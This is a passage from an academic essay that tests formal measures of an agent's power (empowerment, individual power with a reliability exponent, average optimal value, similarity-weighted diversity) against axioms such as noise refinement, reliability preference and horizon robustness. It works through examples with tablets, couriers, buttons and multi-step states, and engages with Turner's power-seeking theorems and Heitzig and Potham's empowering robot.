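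However, this creates a new problem when chance picks the colour. Even at ζ = 1, where the unweighted measure passed this test, the sum is now 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 1.5, and power falls to 0.585 bits. No weights on the separate colours can satisfy both requirements, because choice refinement requires the two weights to add up to 1 and noise refinement requires each to be 1. Putting all the weight on the goal of getting a tablet of either colour amounts to using the coarse description again.

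Average optimal value can do better, because it uses a distribution over whole reward functions rather than just a weight for each goal. If the white and yellow tablets always get the same random reward, the score is 2/3 in all three columns. This distribution builds in the judgement that nobody cares about the colour, so it makes a free choice of colour worthless, as the argument about the two patients requires. It isn't neutral, since swapping the labels "yellow tablet" and "operation" would give the white tablet the same reward as the operation instead.

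In the discussion after a talk by Turner (known online as TurnTrout), Oliver Habryka objected that averaging over a space of utility functions "is not a free operation", because it requires a measure on that space. Someone who sampled only strange utility functions that favour being unable to do things would find that agents want to shut themselves off. Turner answered that for an environment with finitely many states one can use the maximum-entropy distribution, or at least draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution. This gives a kind of neutrality that requires little knowledge of which goals are reasonable. He granted that the choice is less clear with infinitely many utility functions.

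But the last row of the table assumes independent rewards, and its scores change with the description. Turner's answer to Habryka therefore depends on the separate claim that the agent's encoding settles the list of states. Without that claim, treating all states alike means something different for each list. Turner and colleagues' theorems about permuted rewards have the same problem, as the Dreamland example showed. Philosophers of probability know this problem from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that one has no reason to distinguish. On this principle, a book has a 1/2 chance of being red if the possibilities are red and not red, but a 1/3 chance if they are red, blue and green.

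Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises a different objection to neutral assumptions. People who design artificial agents choose the agents' goals with some judgement, and we want to know what the agents will do given those choices. We can't answer that question by assuming almost nothing about the designers. The objection supports using informative weights to predict the behaviour of agents whose designers we know something about. It is weaker when the purpose is to leave a stranger with useful options, because we may not want the result to depend on our guesses about what that stranger will value.

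Heitzig and Potham describe two ways of using data about goals. The first derives the list of possible goals from statistics about people in general, without data about the particular person. Goals that hardly anyone has can then drop out, but the measure still doesn't depend on that person's actual goals, so the weak form of goal independence holds. The second replaces the plain sum with an average over beliefs about the person's goals and updates these beliefs as the machine observes the person, which gives up even the weak form. Depending on how quickly the machine learns, the result lies somewhere between a machine that only empowers people and an ordinary assistant that pursues their goals.

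### Counting similar outcomes as less than two

Both ways of avoiding the problem require deciding whether a difference matters, and often it matters a little. Ecologists have a method for such cases because they face the same problem when they count species. In *Measuring diversity*, Leinster and Cobbold object that the usual indices rate six species of barnacle as highly as six dramatically different species.

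Their remedy is to specify the similarity Z_ij of every pair of species, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. If p_j is the share of species j in the community, then

(Zp)_i = Σ Z_ij · p_j, summed over all species j,

is the average similarity between a member of species i and a randomly chosen member of the community. They call this the ordinariness of species i. The diversity of order 2 is the reciprocal of the average ordinariness, 1/Σ pᵢ(Zp)ᵢ. Other orders q use other kinds of average:

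D_q = (Σ pᵢ(Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)).

Low orders give more weight to rare species. The diversity of order q, D_q, is an effective number, so a community of ten equally abundant species with nothing in common has a diversity of 10 at every order. If no two species have anything in common, log₂ D_q is Rényi's entropy of order q.

We can apply this to power by replacing the shares of species with the probabilities of outcomes. An agent with a menu of sure outcomes can choose these probabilities freely, so a natural score is the highest diversity it can produce. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, prove that if similarity is symmetric, there is always a distribution that maximizes diversity at every order q at once, and the maximum is the same at every order.

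Suppose the white and yellow tablets are 0.9 similar, and neither is at all similar to the operation. Let the patient take each tablet with probability x and have the operation with probability 1 − 2x. The ordinariness of each tablet is x + 0.9x = 1.9x, and that of the operation is 1 − 2x. Both are about 0.487 when x = 1/3.9, or about 0.256. Any average of equal numbers is that number, so diversity is 1/0.487, or about 2.05, whatever the order. This is the maximum diversity. At order 2, for example, the average ordinariness is 7.8x² − 4x + 1, which is lowest at the same x. Leinster and Meckes illustrate the same idea with two species of frog and one of newt. Equal shares would make the pond two-thirds frog, so they expect diversity to be greatest when each frog species has nearer a quarter of the total and the newt nearer half.

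The three outcomes thus count as 2.05. They would count as 2 if the tablets were identical and as 3 if the tablets had nothing in common. If every pair of colours is 0.9 similar, the total stays below 2.12 even with a million colours, whereas an ordinary count would exceed a million. Recording a minor detail therefore changes the score only slightly. Leinster and Cobbold note that for microbes, where it is often unclear what counts as a species, one can estimate diversity directly from the similarities between samples.

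The method also extends to the patient whose pharmacy picks the colour. Replacing both entropies in the definition of empowerment with a version that accounts for similarity, −Σ pᵢ log₂ (Zp)ᵢ, gives 1 bit when the doctor leaves the colour out, 1 bit when chance decides it and 1.04 bits when the patient chooses it. The measure is therefore nearly invariant in this example, although the patient's choice of colour still adds slightly to it.

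The measure is no longer neutral, because swapping the yellow tablet with the operation changes which outcomes are similar. Strict monotonicity can also fail. Suppose a third treatment, an injection, is 0.6 similar to a single kind of tablet and 0.6 similar to the operation. Without the injection, the highest diversity is 2, reached when the patient chooses the tablet and the operation equally often. At those probabilities the injection has an ordinariness of 0.6, more than the 0.5 of the other two, so using it would only lower diversity. The maximum stays at 2, even though some patients may like the injection best. Leinster and Meckes point out that maximizing diversity can eliminate species. The maximum is also harder to calculate, because one has to find out which outcomes to leave out. According to *Quality-diversity in dissimilarity spaces* (2022), the general problem is NP-hard, so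 no known method is fast for every long list, but a laptop can easily handle up to 25 items.

The main drawback is that someone has to supply the similarities. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) makes no assumption about how to measure them, and the measure could be genetic or functional, for example. For power, two treatments might work in similar ways but cost very different amounts. The count also depends on the scale. Leinster and Cobbold suggest turning a distance d into a similarity with the formula e^(−ud), where the user picks the constant u. If one value of u gives a similarity of 0.9, a value ten times as large gives 0.35, and the patient's three outcomes then count as 2.48. People who disagree about the description could still find this useful, because they can argue about how different two outcomes are instead of having to count them as one or two.

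### Power relative to a frame

All three escapes add something to the bare description of the agent's situation. Some researchers would say that this is only to be expected, since one can't even identify an agent without such additions. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame, which consists of four choices:

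- a boundary between the system and its surroundings
- a set of causal variables for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions
- a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful
- a class of changes in behaviour that count as adaptation.

Their example for the boundary comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the world. The choice affects power, because the stick's position is an outcome only if the stick is part of the world. Their example for goals is a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which could be described as having that goal. They mention Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat a system as having goals when doing so helps us understand it, but they leave open which principle for choosing a frame is best. They say that their argument is philosophical and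 that a formal proof is still to come.

The argument is about whether something is an agent at all, so it doesn't directly show anything about how much power an agent has. The impossibility result for menus of sure outcomes is narrower but firmer. Even with the agent and its boundary given, it shows that a neutral measure that rewards additional options must depend on the list of outcomes.

Power can be relative to a frame and still be a fact about the system. The speed of a train relative to the track is a fact about the train and the track, and it can likewise be a fact that a patient has 1 bit of power relative to a list of treatments. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of someone's perspective and not of the system, but the same objection to measures of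 power would be too strong. The comparison with speed doesn't give a reason to use one list of treatments and not a longer one. That reason has to come from the purpose of the measurement, such as predicting what a robot with a particular camera will do or protecting the choices that patients care about.

Some comparisons between menus still hold when the description changes. If one menu contains another when the doctor records the colours, it still does when the doctor leaves them out, because merging outcomes changes the lotteries on both menus in the same way. So if one description refines another, the dominance order never ranks two menus in opposite ways under the two descriptions, though a strict ranking may become a tie when the doctor merges outcomes or disappear when the doctor splits them. The ranking can reverse between descriptions that record entirely different things. For example,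 a patient who can choose only the colour has more power than one who can choose only the treatment if the doctor records only colours, and less if the doctor records only treatments.

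## Whether reliability fits with the other requirements

Noise refinement is compatible with neutrality and strict monotonicity, but it conflicts with reliability preference, which requires power to rise when probability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. The weaker requirement, reliability sensitivity, is much easier to reconcile with the others.

### Two readings of the weak form

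In the earlier example, the remote control that opens a gate nine times in ten has a larger menu than the one that opens it eight times in ten, so any strictly monotonic measure assigns more power to the owner of the more reliable remote. On this reading, reliability sensitivity is a special case of strict monotonicity, so the sum of projections described earlier satisfies it too.

The owner's ability to leave the button alone matters. If one gate opens with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.8, whatever their owners do, swapping the labels "open" and "shut" turns one case into the other. A neutral measure therefore has to give both owners the same power. Reliability sensitivity is reasonable only if making one outcome more reliable doesn't make any other outcome less attainable.

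A broader reading applies to any two situations, even if neither menu contains the other. It requires one situation to have more power than the other if some outcome is more attainable in it and none is less attainable. The sum of each outcome's highest attainable probability meets this condition. This score is also neutral, weakly monotonic and invariant under noise refinement.

But no continuous measure can meet both the broader condition and strict monotonicity. Suppose that each option in the earlier menu (outcome a, and a coin toss between b and c) fails one time in ten, in which case nothing happens, and that the agent can also choose to do nothing. Adding an equally unreliable coin toss between a and b must raise power by strict monotonicity, although no outcome becomes more attainable. Now suppose that, instead of adding this coin toss, we make the two original options fail slightly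 less often. Then a, b and c are all more attainable than in the enlarged menu, so the broader condition requires a higher score than the enlarged menu's, however small the improvement. A continuous measure can't meet this requirement, because a small enough improvement leaves the score close to the original menu's, and therefore below the enlarged menu's.

A ranking could meet both conditions by comparing attainability first and using additional options only to break ties, but no measure that gives each situation a single number can reproduce such a ranking. The narrower reading seems better because the broader condition doesn't account for agents that gain more from the new coin toss than from a tiny drop in the failure rate, such as one that values b at 1, a at 0.9 and the rest at 0.

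### Why reliability preference conflicts with noise refinement

Suppose a courier is certain to deliver a parcel. The probability of rain is 0.3, and the probability that the recipient is at home is 0.4. A modeller who records the weather splits "delivered" into two outcomes with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. A modeller who records whether the recipient is at home gets 0.4 and 0.6.

If noise refinement leaves power unchanged, the courier has the same power under both descriptions as when the modeller records only the delivery. But moving 0.1 from the less attainable outcome to the more attainable one turns 0.4 and 0.6 into 0.3 and 0.7, so if each recorded outcome is a goal, reliability preference requires the courier to have more power when the modeller records the weather. No measure can then satisfy both requirements. The argument doesn't depend on neutrality, monotonicity, or power being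 a sum over outcomes.

For measures that do order situations by a sum Σ f(x), where x is the highest attainable probability of each outcome, we can work out what each requirement allows. Splitting an outcome into variants with probabilities p and 1 − p replaces the term f(x) with two others, so invariance requires

f(x) = f(px) + f((1 − p)x)

for every x and p. Splitting an outcome into n equally likely variants gives f(x) = n · f(x/n), and it follows that f(m/n) = (m/n) · f(1) for all fractions up to 1. Since f is increasing, the same holds for the numbers in between, so f is linear. Reliability preference requires f to be strictly convex, as in the derivation of individual power. A strictly convex f with f(0) = 0 makes the right-hand side smaller than f(x), so every such split lowers measured power.

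The loss can be large. With f(x) = x^ζ, splitting an outcome into n equally likely variants multiplies its term by n^(1−ζ). At ζ = 2, recording a random day of the week with every outcome lowers everyone's individual power by log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. This leaves the ranking of people unchanged, but splitting only some outcomes can change it. For example, a person who can guarantee any one of three outcomes has more power than a person who can guarantee either of two. If the modeller splits each of the first person's outcomes into two equally likely variants, that person's sum falls from 3 to 6 × 1/4 = 1.5, below the second person's 2.

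Heitzig and Potham's example, in which two certain outcomes give more power than two coin tosses, offers little support for reliability preference. If the tosses lead to four different outcomes, noise refinement turns the two certain outcomes into these tosses, so invariance requires both cases to give equal power. The example is most convincing if one result of each toss is a failure. Each goal is then attainable with probability 1/2 instead of 1, and the weak form of reliability preference is enough to explain the judgement.

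One way to avoid the conflict is to keep a fixed list of broad goals, as with the tablet and the operation. The other is to give up reliability preference and set ζ to 1, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do in their simulation.

### Is there a reason to favour reliable options?

Philosophical work on ability gives reliability preference some support. Kikkert, in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, argues that exercising an ability requires local control, which distinguishes it from lucky success, such as a novice happening to solve a Rubik's cube while blindfolded. An exponent ζ above 1 discounts such cases heavily. A hundred goals with a 1% chance each count as much as one sure goal at ζ = 1, but only a hundredth as much at ζ = 2.

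But Kikkert describes a second kind of robustness, the ability to act in a variety of circumstances. A single probability can't separate this from control. Suppose one archer always hits the target on calm days and never on windy ones, and half of all days are calm. Another archer hits it half the time in any weather. Before anyone knows the weather, both have a capability of 1/2, so they have the same individual power at every ζ, although only the first has full control on calm days.

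Reliability preference also has a drawback, because it adds to the measure an aversion to chance that the agents themselves may not have. Heitzig and Potham note that their formula resembles rank-dependent utility theory, which describes people who weight probabilities unevenly, with p^ζ as the weight of a probability p. At ζ = 2, a half chance of success counts for a quarter as much as certainty, while an agent that maximizes expected utility counts it for half as much. It is therefore hard to see why ζ should be above 1 in a measure used to predict expected utility maximizers. A designer who wants a robot to protect people from uncertainty has more reason to choose a higher value, but that is a choice about the robot's behaviour.

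### How many unreliable options equal a sure one?

Someone who accepts reliability preference still has to choose ζ. Suppose four jobs each require a different machine. One shed contains all four machines, but each starts only half the time. Another contains just one of them, which always starts. If doing each job is a separate goal, the sums are 4 × (1/2)^ζ for the first shed and 1 for the second.

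| Exponent ζ | Four unreliable machines | One reliable machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1.5 | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 3 | −1 bit | 0 bits |

Heitzig and Potham's axioms allow every exponent ζ above 1, so they don't determine which shed gives more power. One certain goal gives as much power as (1/q)^ζ goals that can each be achieved with probability q. At ζ = 2, that is four goals with probability 1/2 or a hundred with probability 1/10. At ζ = 3, the numbers rise to eight and a thousand.

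The earlier interpretation of ζ = 2 as two attempts extends to other whole numbers, so the disagreement is about how many times a person needs to succeed. If a random job comes up once, the chance of doing it is 1/2 with the first shed and 1/4 with the second. If the same job comes up twice, the chance of doing it both times is 1/4 with either shed. If it comes up three times, the chance of doing it every time is 1/8 with the first shed and still 1/4 with the second. The number of times a job must be done can settle the exponent for a particular use, but an axiom about power in general can't.

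### A gain in reliability that empowerment misses

Empowerment has no exponent to choose, but it fails even reliability sensitivity. Suppose an agent has two buttons, which produce outcomes a, b and c with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Adding a third button with probabilities (0.32, 0.32, 0.36) expands the agent's options, because every mixture of the original two gives c a probability of exactly 0.1. An agent that wants c can now get it with probability 0.36, but its empowerment stays the same.

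| Measure | Two buttons | Three buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.447 bits | 0.447 bits |
| Individual power, ζ = 1, outcomes as goals | 0.766 bits | 0.971 bits |
| Individual power, ζ = 2, outcomes as goals | 0.367 bits | 0.495 bits |
| Average optimal value, uniform rewards | 0.617 | 0.628 |

In the earlier example where empowerment failed strict monotonicity, no outcome became more attainable, and individual power didn't change either. Here one outcome becomes more than three times as attainable and none becomes less attainable, but empowerment still doesn't change.

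The explanation involves the divergence of a lottery P from a lottery Q,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(o) · log₂(P(o)/Q(o)),

which is zero if they are the same and otherwise positive. The mutual information between button and outcome is the average divergence of the buttons' lotteries from their mixture. If the agent presses each of the two original buttons half the time, the mixture is Q* = (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). Each button's divergence from it is

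0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.45) = 0.447 bits.

The outcome c contributes nothing because it has the same probability in both lotteries. For the third button, the divergence from Q* is

0.64 · log₂(0.32/0.45) + 0.36 · log₂(0.36/0.1) = 0.350 bits.

*Analysis of the Convergence Speed of the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm* (Nakagawa, Takei and colleagues, 2020) gives the test for whether such a button matters. A way of randomizing achieves the channel capacity if and only if all options in use have the same divergence from the resulting mixture and no unused option has a greater one. The third button's divergence is below 0.447, so the best way to randomize still leaves it unused.

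The condition is sufficient because, however the agent randomizes, the average divergence of the options from Q* equals the mutual information plus the divergence of the new mixture from Q*. The last term is never negative, so the mutual information can't exceed the average divergence. None of the three buttons has a divergence above 0.447 bits, so the mutual information can't exceed that. For example, if the agent pressed the third button a tenth of the time and divided the rest equally between the other two, the mutual information would fall to 0.432 bits.

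In *On the Search Algorithm for the Output Distribution*, Nakagawa, Watabe and Sabu (2016) compare the calculation to finding the smallest circle that encloses a set of points. The lotteries are the points, Q* is the centre and the capacity is the radius, with divergence in place of distance. If three points form an obtuse triangle, the two ends of its longest side determine the circle, and the third point, which here corresponds to the new button, lies inside.

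The third button could give c a probability of almost 0.4, with a and b sharing the rest equally, without changing empowerment. With probabilities (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), an example from the 2020 paper, empowerment is highest when the agent presses the third button 13.8% of the time, but it rises only to 0.466 bits. This makes sense for signalling, because the third button also produces outcomes that the other buttons produce, which blurs the message. But as a measure of what an agent can bring about, empowerment gives little or no weight to the third button's chance of producing c, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants c.

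### Too many options for a fallible chooser

So far, the agents have always pressed the best button for their goal. Heitzig and Potham also consider a person who chooses with errors. Such a person picks an option with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is 1 for the option they want and 0 for every other. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they make fewer mistakes. With k options, each of which leads to its own outcome, the chance of picking the right one is

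e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

Each of the k goals has this capability, so individual power is log₂ k + ζ log₂(e^β/(e^β + k − 1)). Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), and hence

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

At β = 2 and ζ = 2 this is about 6.4, and the best whole number is six. In the next table, β is 2. The last column gives the empowerment of the channel from the option the person wants to the outcome they get, so it accounts for the errors.

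| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 | Empowerment, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.82 bits | 0.63 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.84 bits | 1.09 bits | 0.67 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 2.49 bits | 0.65 bits | 0.41 bits |
| 100 | 7% | 2.80 bits | −1.05 bits | 0.11 bits |

At ζ = 2, a person with more than 40 options has less power than a person with only one. The best number of options falls to three at ζ = 3 and rises to about 13 at ζ = 1.5. At ζ = 1 there is no peak, and power keeps rising towards 2.89 bits as options are added. So even with errors, adding options reduces individual power only if the measure gives extra weight to reliability.

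Heitzig and Potham contrast their robot with one that maximizes empowerment, which they say would offer people as many options as possible. A robot that maximizes ordinary empowerment would do this, because ordinary empowerment assumes that people can press whichever button they like and therefore equals log₂ k here. Empowerment with errors peaks at 0.68 bits, with five options. Much of the contrast therefore comes from whether one includes errors rather than from the choice of measure.

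The same behaviour can also be consistent with wanting more options. *Recursive Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2012) studies two rules that both give the usual logistic choice probabilities in a one-off decision. Heitzig and Potham's probabilities are a case of these. The rules differ in how a person views future menus and future randomness. Under one rule, which applied economists commonly use, people like flexibility. Under the other, they are averse to errors, and adding undesirable options makes a menu worse. *Dynamic Logit With Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) describes a range of cases. At one end, people always want more options, and in the others they prefer to remove options whose value is below some threshold.

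Someone who picks the expected dish only 60% of the time isn't necessarily making a mistake the other 40%. They may have wanted something else on those days, in which case a longer menu helps. To tell mistakes from changes in taste, we would have to observe how people choose between menus as well as how they choose from them.

### Options offered and options within reach

If weak monotonicity applies to the options on offer, individual power violates it for fallible people, since going from six options to twenty lowers their power. But the reason for accepting monotonicity was that an agent can ignore a new option. The person in Heitzig and Potham's model can't do that, because they sometimes choose each additional option by mistake.

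This suggests applying monotonicity to what the person can do. The menu would then consist of lotteries, each the result of trying to get one of the options. With six options, the person can get any one of them 60% of the time. With twenty, no attempt succeeds more than 28% of the time, so the new menu doesn't contain the old one, and monotonicity doesn't require power to rise. For perfect planners, this version of monotonicity is the same as the original.

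Turner and colleagues give another reason to look at what the agent can do. There is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery. In their formal example, an agent has an astronomical number of actions. In one room, half of them lead to one final state and half to another. In a second room, one action leads to a third state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. With uniform rewards, average optimal value is 2/3 in the first room and 3/4 in the second. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the actions that lead to the third and fourth states. If it knows how to reach only the fifth state, the second room is worth 1/2 to it, less than the first.

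Turner and colleagues therefore define a version of their measure that depends on the best policy the agent knows for each reward function. When the agent starts with access to both rooms and the discount rate is close to 1, its score is 1/2 if it knows nothing, 3/4 if it can find three of the final states, and 5/6 if it can find all five. The agent's power grows as it learns, even though its surroundings stay the same.

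On this approach, power also depends on how options are presented. A person with β = 2 who faces 36 options at once has a 17% chance of picking the right one, and at ζ = 2 their individual power is 0.13 bits. If the options are sorted into six groups of six, and finding the right group is as easy as finding the right option within it, the chance of success rises to 0.60², or about 36%. Power rises to 2.19 bits, even though the person still has the same 36 options.

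An extra step can also help by catching mistakes. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person orders a robot to do A or B but makes a mistake in 10% of their responses. If the robot asks for confirmation and the person doesn't confirm, the process starts again. With a discount rate of 0.99 per step, the person's capability for each goal is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. A robot that maximizes the person's power is therefore most likely to ask once.

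The drawback is that the measure then depends on someone's estimate of how fallible people are. A robot that assumes β = 2 would offer six options to a person whose β is 4. At ζ = 2, that person has 2.33 bits of power with six options but would have 3.80 bits with 54. Monotonicity for the options on offer would rule out this kind of paternalism, but it would also require the robot to count every additional option as harmless. If people can find the button, a short list with a button for seeing the rest would avoid most of the loss in either case.

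## Whether a ranking of power can hold at every horizon

In most of the examples so far, the agent chose once and the outcome followed. But when effects unfold over several steps, an agent can have many options tomorrow and few the day after. The strong form of horizon robustness requires a measure to rank situations the same way on both days, and no strictly monotonic measure can do this in general.

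### More choice now, less later

Suppose an agent in state X can move to any of three states, all of which lead to the same final state. An agent in state Y can move to either of two states, each of which leads to a choice between two new ones.

| Steps ahead | States to choose from, X | States to choose from, Y | Empowerment, X | Empowerment, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
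| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Under a neutral, strictly monotonic measure, a choice among a larger number of sure outcomes always gives more power, so X ranks higher at one step and Y ranks higher at two. The ranking still reverses if the measure counts whole sequences of states, because X offers three sequences at both horizons, while Y offers two at one step and four at two steps.

Measures with a discount rate also reverse the order of X and Y. If the final states last forever and rewards are independent and uniform, average optimal value is 3/4 − γ/4 in X. In Y it rises from 2/3 to 4/5 as γ goes from 0 to 1, and the two are equal at a γ of about 0.31. For individual power at ζ = 2, with each later state as a goal, the sums are 3γ² + γ⁴ for X and 2γ² + 4γ⁴ for Y, so the order changes at a γ of about 0.58. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022),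 contains a similar reversal for average optimal value and distinguishes "short-term" power, with γ near 0, from "long-term" power, with γ near 1.

A measure that gives up neutrality can treat some states as more important than others, but it must still reverse its ranking somewhere if it is strictly monotonic and scores a menu of states the same way at every horizon. Let p and q be two states, with p alone scoring at least as high as q alone. Suppose Ann can go to p or to a third state m, while Ben can go only to q. By strict monotonicity, Ann has more power at one step. Now suppose that p and m both lead only to r, while q leads to a choice between r and t. At two steps Ann can reach only r and Ben can reach r or t, so Ben has more power.

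### What dominance at the first step guarantees

Some rankings do hold at every horizon. Let X and Y now be any two states, and suppose that every distribution over next states available from Y is also available from X. Then X also dominates Y at every later step. Whatever plan an agent follows from Y, an agent in X can produce the same distribution over next states, then continue from the state it reaches as the agent from Y would. If the agent from Y had different plans for the same state, depending on how it got there, the agent from X can pick one of them at random with the right probabilities. The two agents then have the same probability of being in any given state at every later step.

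A weakly monotonic measure therefore never ranks X below Y at any horizon, though a strict advantage may become a tie if the extra options all lead to the same place. So reversals arise only between situations where neither dominates the other at the first step. Ann and Ben are such a pair, because they have no next state in common. Ben's menu dominates Ann's at two steps, but this doesn't prevent the reversal, because neither menu dominates at one step.

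The argument assumes that the description of a state is complete, so that what can happen next depends only on the state and the agent's action. Suppose a model records which town a driver is in but not how much fuel is in the tank. In one step, a driver with an almost empty tank may be able to reach every town that another driver can, plus one more, but then be stuck. This driver appears to dominate at the first step, but the other has more options at the second. If the model records the fuel, being in a town with an empty tank and being there with half a tank are different states, and the apparent dominance disappears. The agent must also be able to tell which state it is in. Turner and colleagues assume this in their theorems and leave partially observable environments to future work.

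They also prove a result that covers more pairs than dominance does. Suppose rewards are independent draws from one distribution. If a single relabelling that swaps states in pairs turns every possible future from Y into a possible future from X, then X has at least as much average optimal value as Y at every discount rate. The relabelling must work for whole futures at once. In the table, one relabelling fits Y's options into X's at the first step and another fits X's into Y's at the second, but neither works for both steps. Turner and colleagues describe the required symmetries as hard to satisfy.

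Tarsney doesn't need a horizon because his menus contain only the final outcomes of a decision tree. But someone has to decide where the tree ends. X has the larger choice if it ends after one step, but Y does if it ends after two.

### Equal delays

Since the strong form is out of reach, one could ask for something weaker. The delay invariance of Heitzig and Potham, for example, requires only that an equal wait not change the order of two situations. Average optimal value meets this requirement when rewards are independent and uniform. Turner's thesis shows that if an agent must first pass through ℓ states without any choice, its score is

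(1 − γ^ℓ) · 1/2 + γ^ℓ · P,

where P is its score at the end of the wait. An equal wait shrinks the difference between two scores by a factor of γ^ℓ but leaves their order unchanged.

Empowerment measured over a fixed number of steps fails the requirement. Over two steps, Y has 2 bits of empowerment and X has none. If both agents must first wait one step, they have only one step left in which to choose, and the ranking reverses, with X at 1.58 bits and Y at 1.

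Failing delay invariance isn't always a fault in a measure. If a contract must be signed by Friday, an equal delay for everyone can hurt someone whose options open up slowly more than someone whose options are available immediately. Delay invariance rules out measures with a fixed deadline, even when the question involves a deadline. It also doesn't settle how X and Y compare.

### The limit of a very patient agent

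The weak form of horizon robustness requires the ranking to stop changing beyond some horizon. Empowerment doesn't meet this requirement. Turner and colleagues give an example in which empowerment alternates between even and odd numbers of steps, so it never converges. Suppose two couriers can each choose between two shops when leaving the depot, and must return to the depot after each visit. The courier who starts at the depot has 1 bit of empowerment at odd horizons and none at even ones. The courier who starts at a shop has the reverse, so their ranking flips with every additional step.

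Average optimal value behaves better because it changes continuously with γ all the way to the limit at 1, as Turner and colleagues prove for any bounded distribution of rewards. So if one state scores strictly higher than another in the limit, it also scores higher at every γ close enough to 1. The courier at the depot scores (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), and the courier at the shop scores (1/2 + 2γ/3)/(1 + γ). The depot score is higher at every γ below 1, and both scores approach 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

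Continuity doesn't determine what happens near such ties. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* states a stronger result, that for every bounded distribution the whole ranking is constant once γ is close enough to 1. The proof is that the scores change at a bounded rate, so the difference between two of them can change sign only finitely often. This doesn't follow, because with x = 1 − γ, the function x² sin(1/x) has a bounded slope but changes sign infinitely often as x approaches 0.

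The conclusion still holds for independent uniform rewards, because the score is then a ratio of polynomials in γ on each of finitely many intervals, and the difference between two such functions can't keep changing sign. But it is false for some unusual distributions. Suppose each of two states offers a choice between a detour, worth 1 for one step and 0 afterwards, and a permanent reward, which is Z₁ from one state and Z₂ from the other. Their scores are the means of max(x, Z₁) and max(x, Z₂), where x = 1 − γ. The second derivative of each mean with respect to x is the density of the permanent reward at x. One can therefore choose two densities with equal means whose difference near 0 is the second derivative of a small multiple of x⁴ sin(1/x). The scores then differ by that multiple, so their order keeps reversing as γ approaches 1. Nobody is likely to choose such a distribution by accident,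 so in practice the ranking settles.

How close γ must be to 1 depends on the environment. Suppose one agent can choose between two sure outcomes now, and another can choose among three after ℓ steps. By the formula for delays, the second agent has the higher score only if γ^ℓ is above 2/3. For a wait of 10 steps, γ must be above 0.960, and for a wait of 100, above 0.996. This threshold approaches 1 as the wait grows, so no single discount rate below 1 is high enough for every case.

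Taking the limit removes this problem, but temporary differences then no longer count. In the limit, a prisoner who is certain to be released in thirty years has the same power as if they were released today. Turner and colleagues show that if two states can each reach the other with certainty in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their scores differ by at most 1 − γ. Such states tie in the limit, as do states that are certain to reach each other after any number of steps, so only irreversible differences remain.

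The limit is also a poor guide to action. Turner's thesis proves that if an agent can stay where it is, no other action leads to more power in the limit, because the agent can still reach later anything it could reach by moving now. An agent that maximized power in the limit could therefore wait forever without losing any.

### Adding up the horizons

A third approach is to compute power at each horizon and add up the results with fixed weights. With the empowerment values in the table, X comes first if the first step has more than about 77% of the weight, and Y comes first otherwise. This gives a single ranking, but it requires deciding in advance how much each horizon matters.

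Summing scores over horizons also makes their spacing matter. Although log₂ k and k/(k + 1) rank menus of k sure outcomes in the same order, their sums over horizons can disagree. Suppose one town offers two outcomes after one step and four after two, while another offers one and then nine. With equal weights, the towns average 1.5 and 1.58 bits under log₂ k, so the second ranks higher, but 0.73 and 0.70 under k/(k + 1), so the first does. An axiom that settles the order of menus at each horizon is therefore not enough to settle the overall ranking.

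Scoring each horizon separately can also credit an agent with choices it can't combine. In Y, the better of the two next states may not lead to the best of the four final ones. Adding k/(k + 1) over the horizons gives 0.733 at γ = 0.5, but the best single plan is worth only 0.690 on average. Turner's thesis proves that the sum is exact when all the states an agent could be in at a given step lead to the same next states, as in X. Otherwise, the sum is only an upper bound.

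Together, fixed weights and delay invariance require the weights to shrink by the same factor at each step. A one-step wait moves every score to the next weight, so if the ratio between successive weights varied, the wait would reverse the ranking of some pairs of situations. The constant factor brings back a discount rate, but the two requirements don't determine its value.

Heitzig and Potham get a similar result when they combine people's power at successive moments. Their axioms require, for example, that two sequences keep their order when the same value is placed at the start of both, and that moving power to an earlier time be an improvement. The axioms allow a discounted sum and two logarithmic variants, and they choose the one that favours an even spread over time. The designer of their robot therefore has to choose two discount rates, one for how soon people can attain their goals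 and one for how soon they have power.

### Does naming the horizon solve the problem?

A measure can avoid all these difficulties by stating its horizon, as in "1.58 bits at one step". One view is that such a measure has failed the requirement. People wanted horizon robustness because the modeller's choice of how far to look ahead shouldn't decide who has more power, and stating the choice doesn't make it less arbitrary. A robot that has to send someone to X or to Y can't act on two rankings at once, and a designer who prefers X can justify it by choosing a short horizon.

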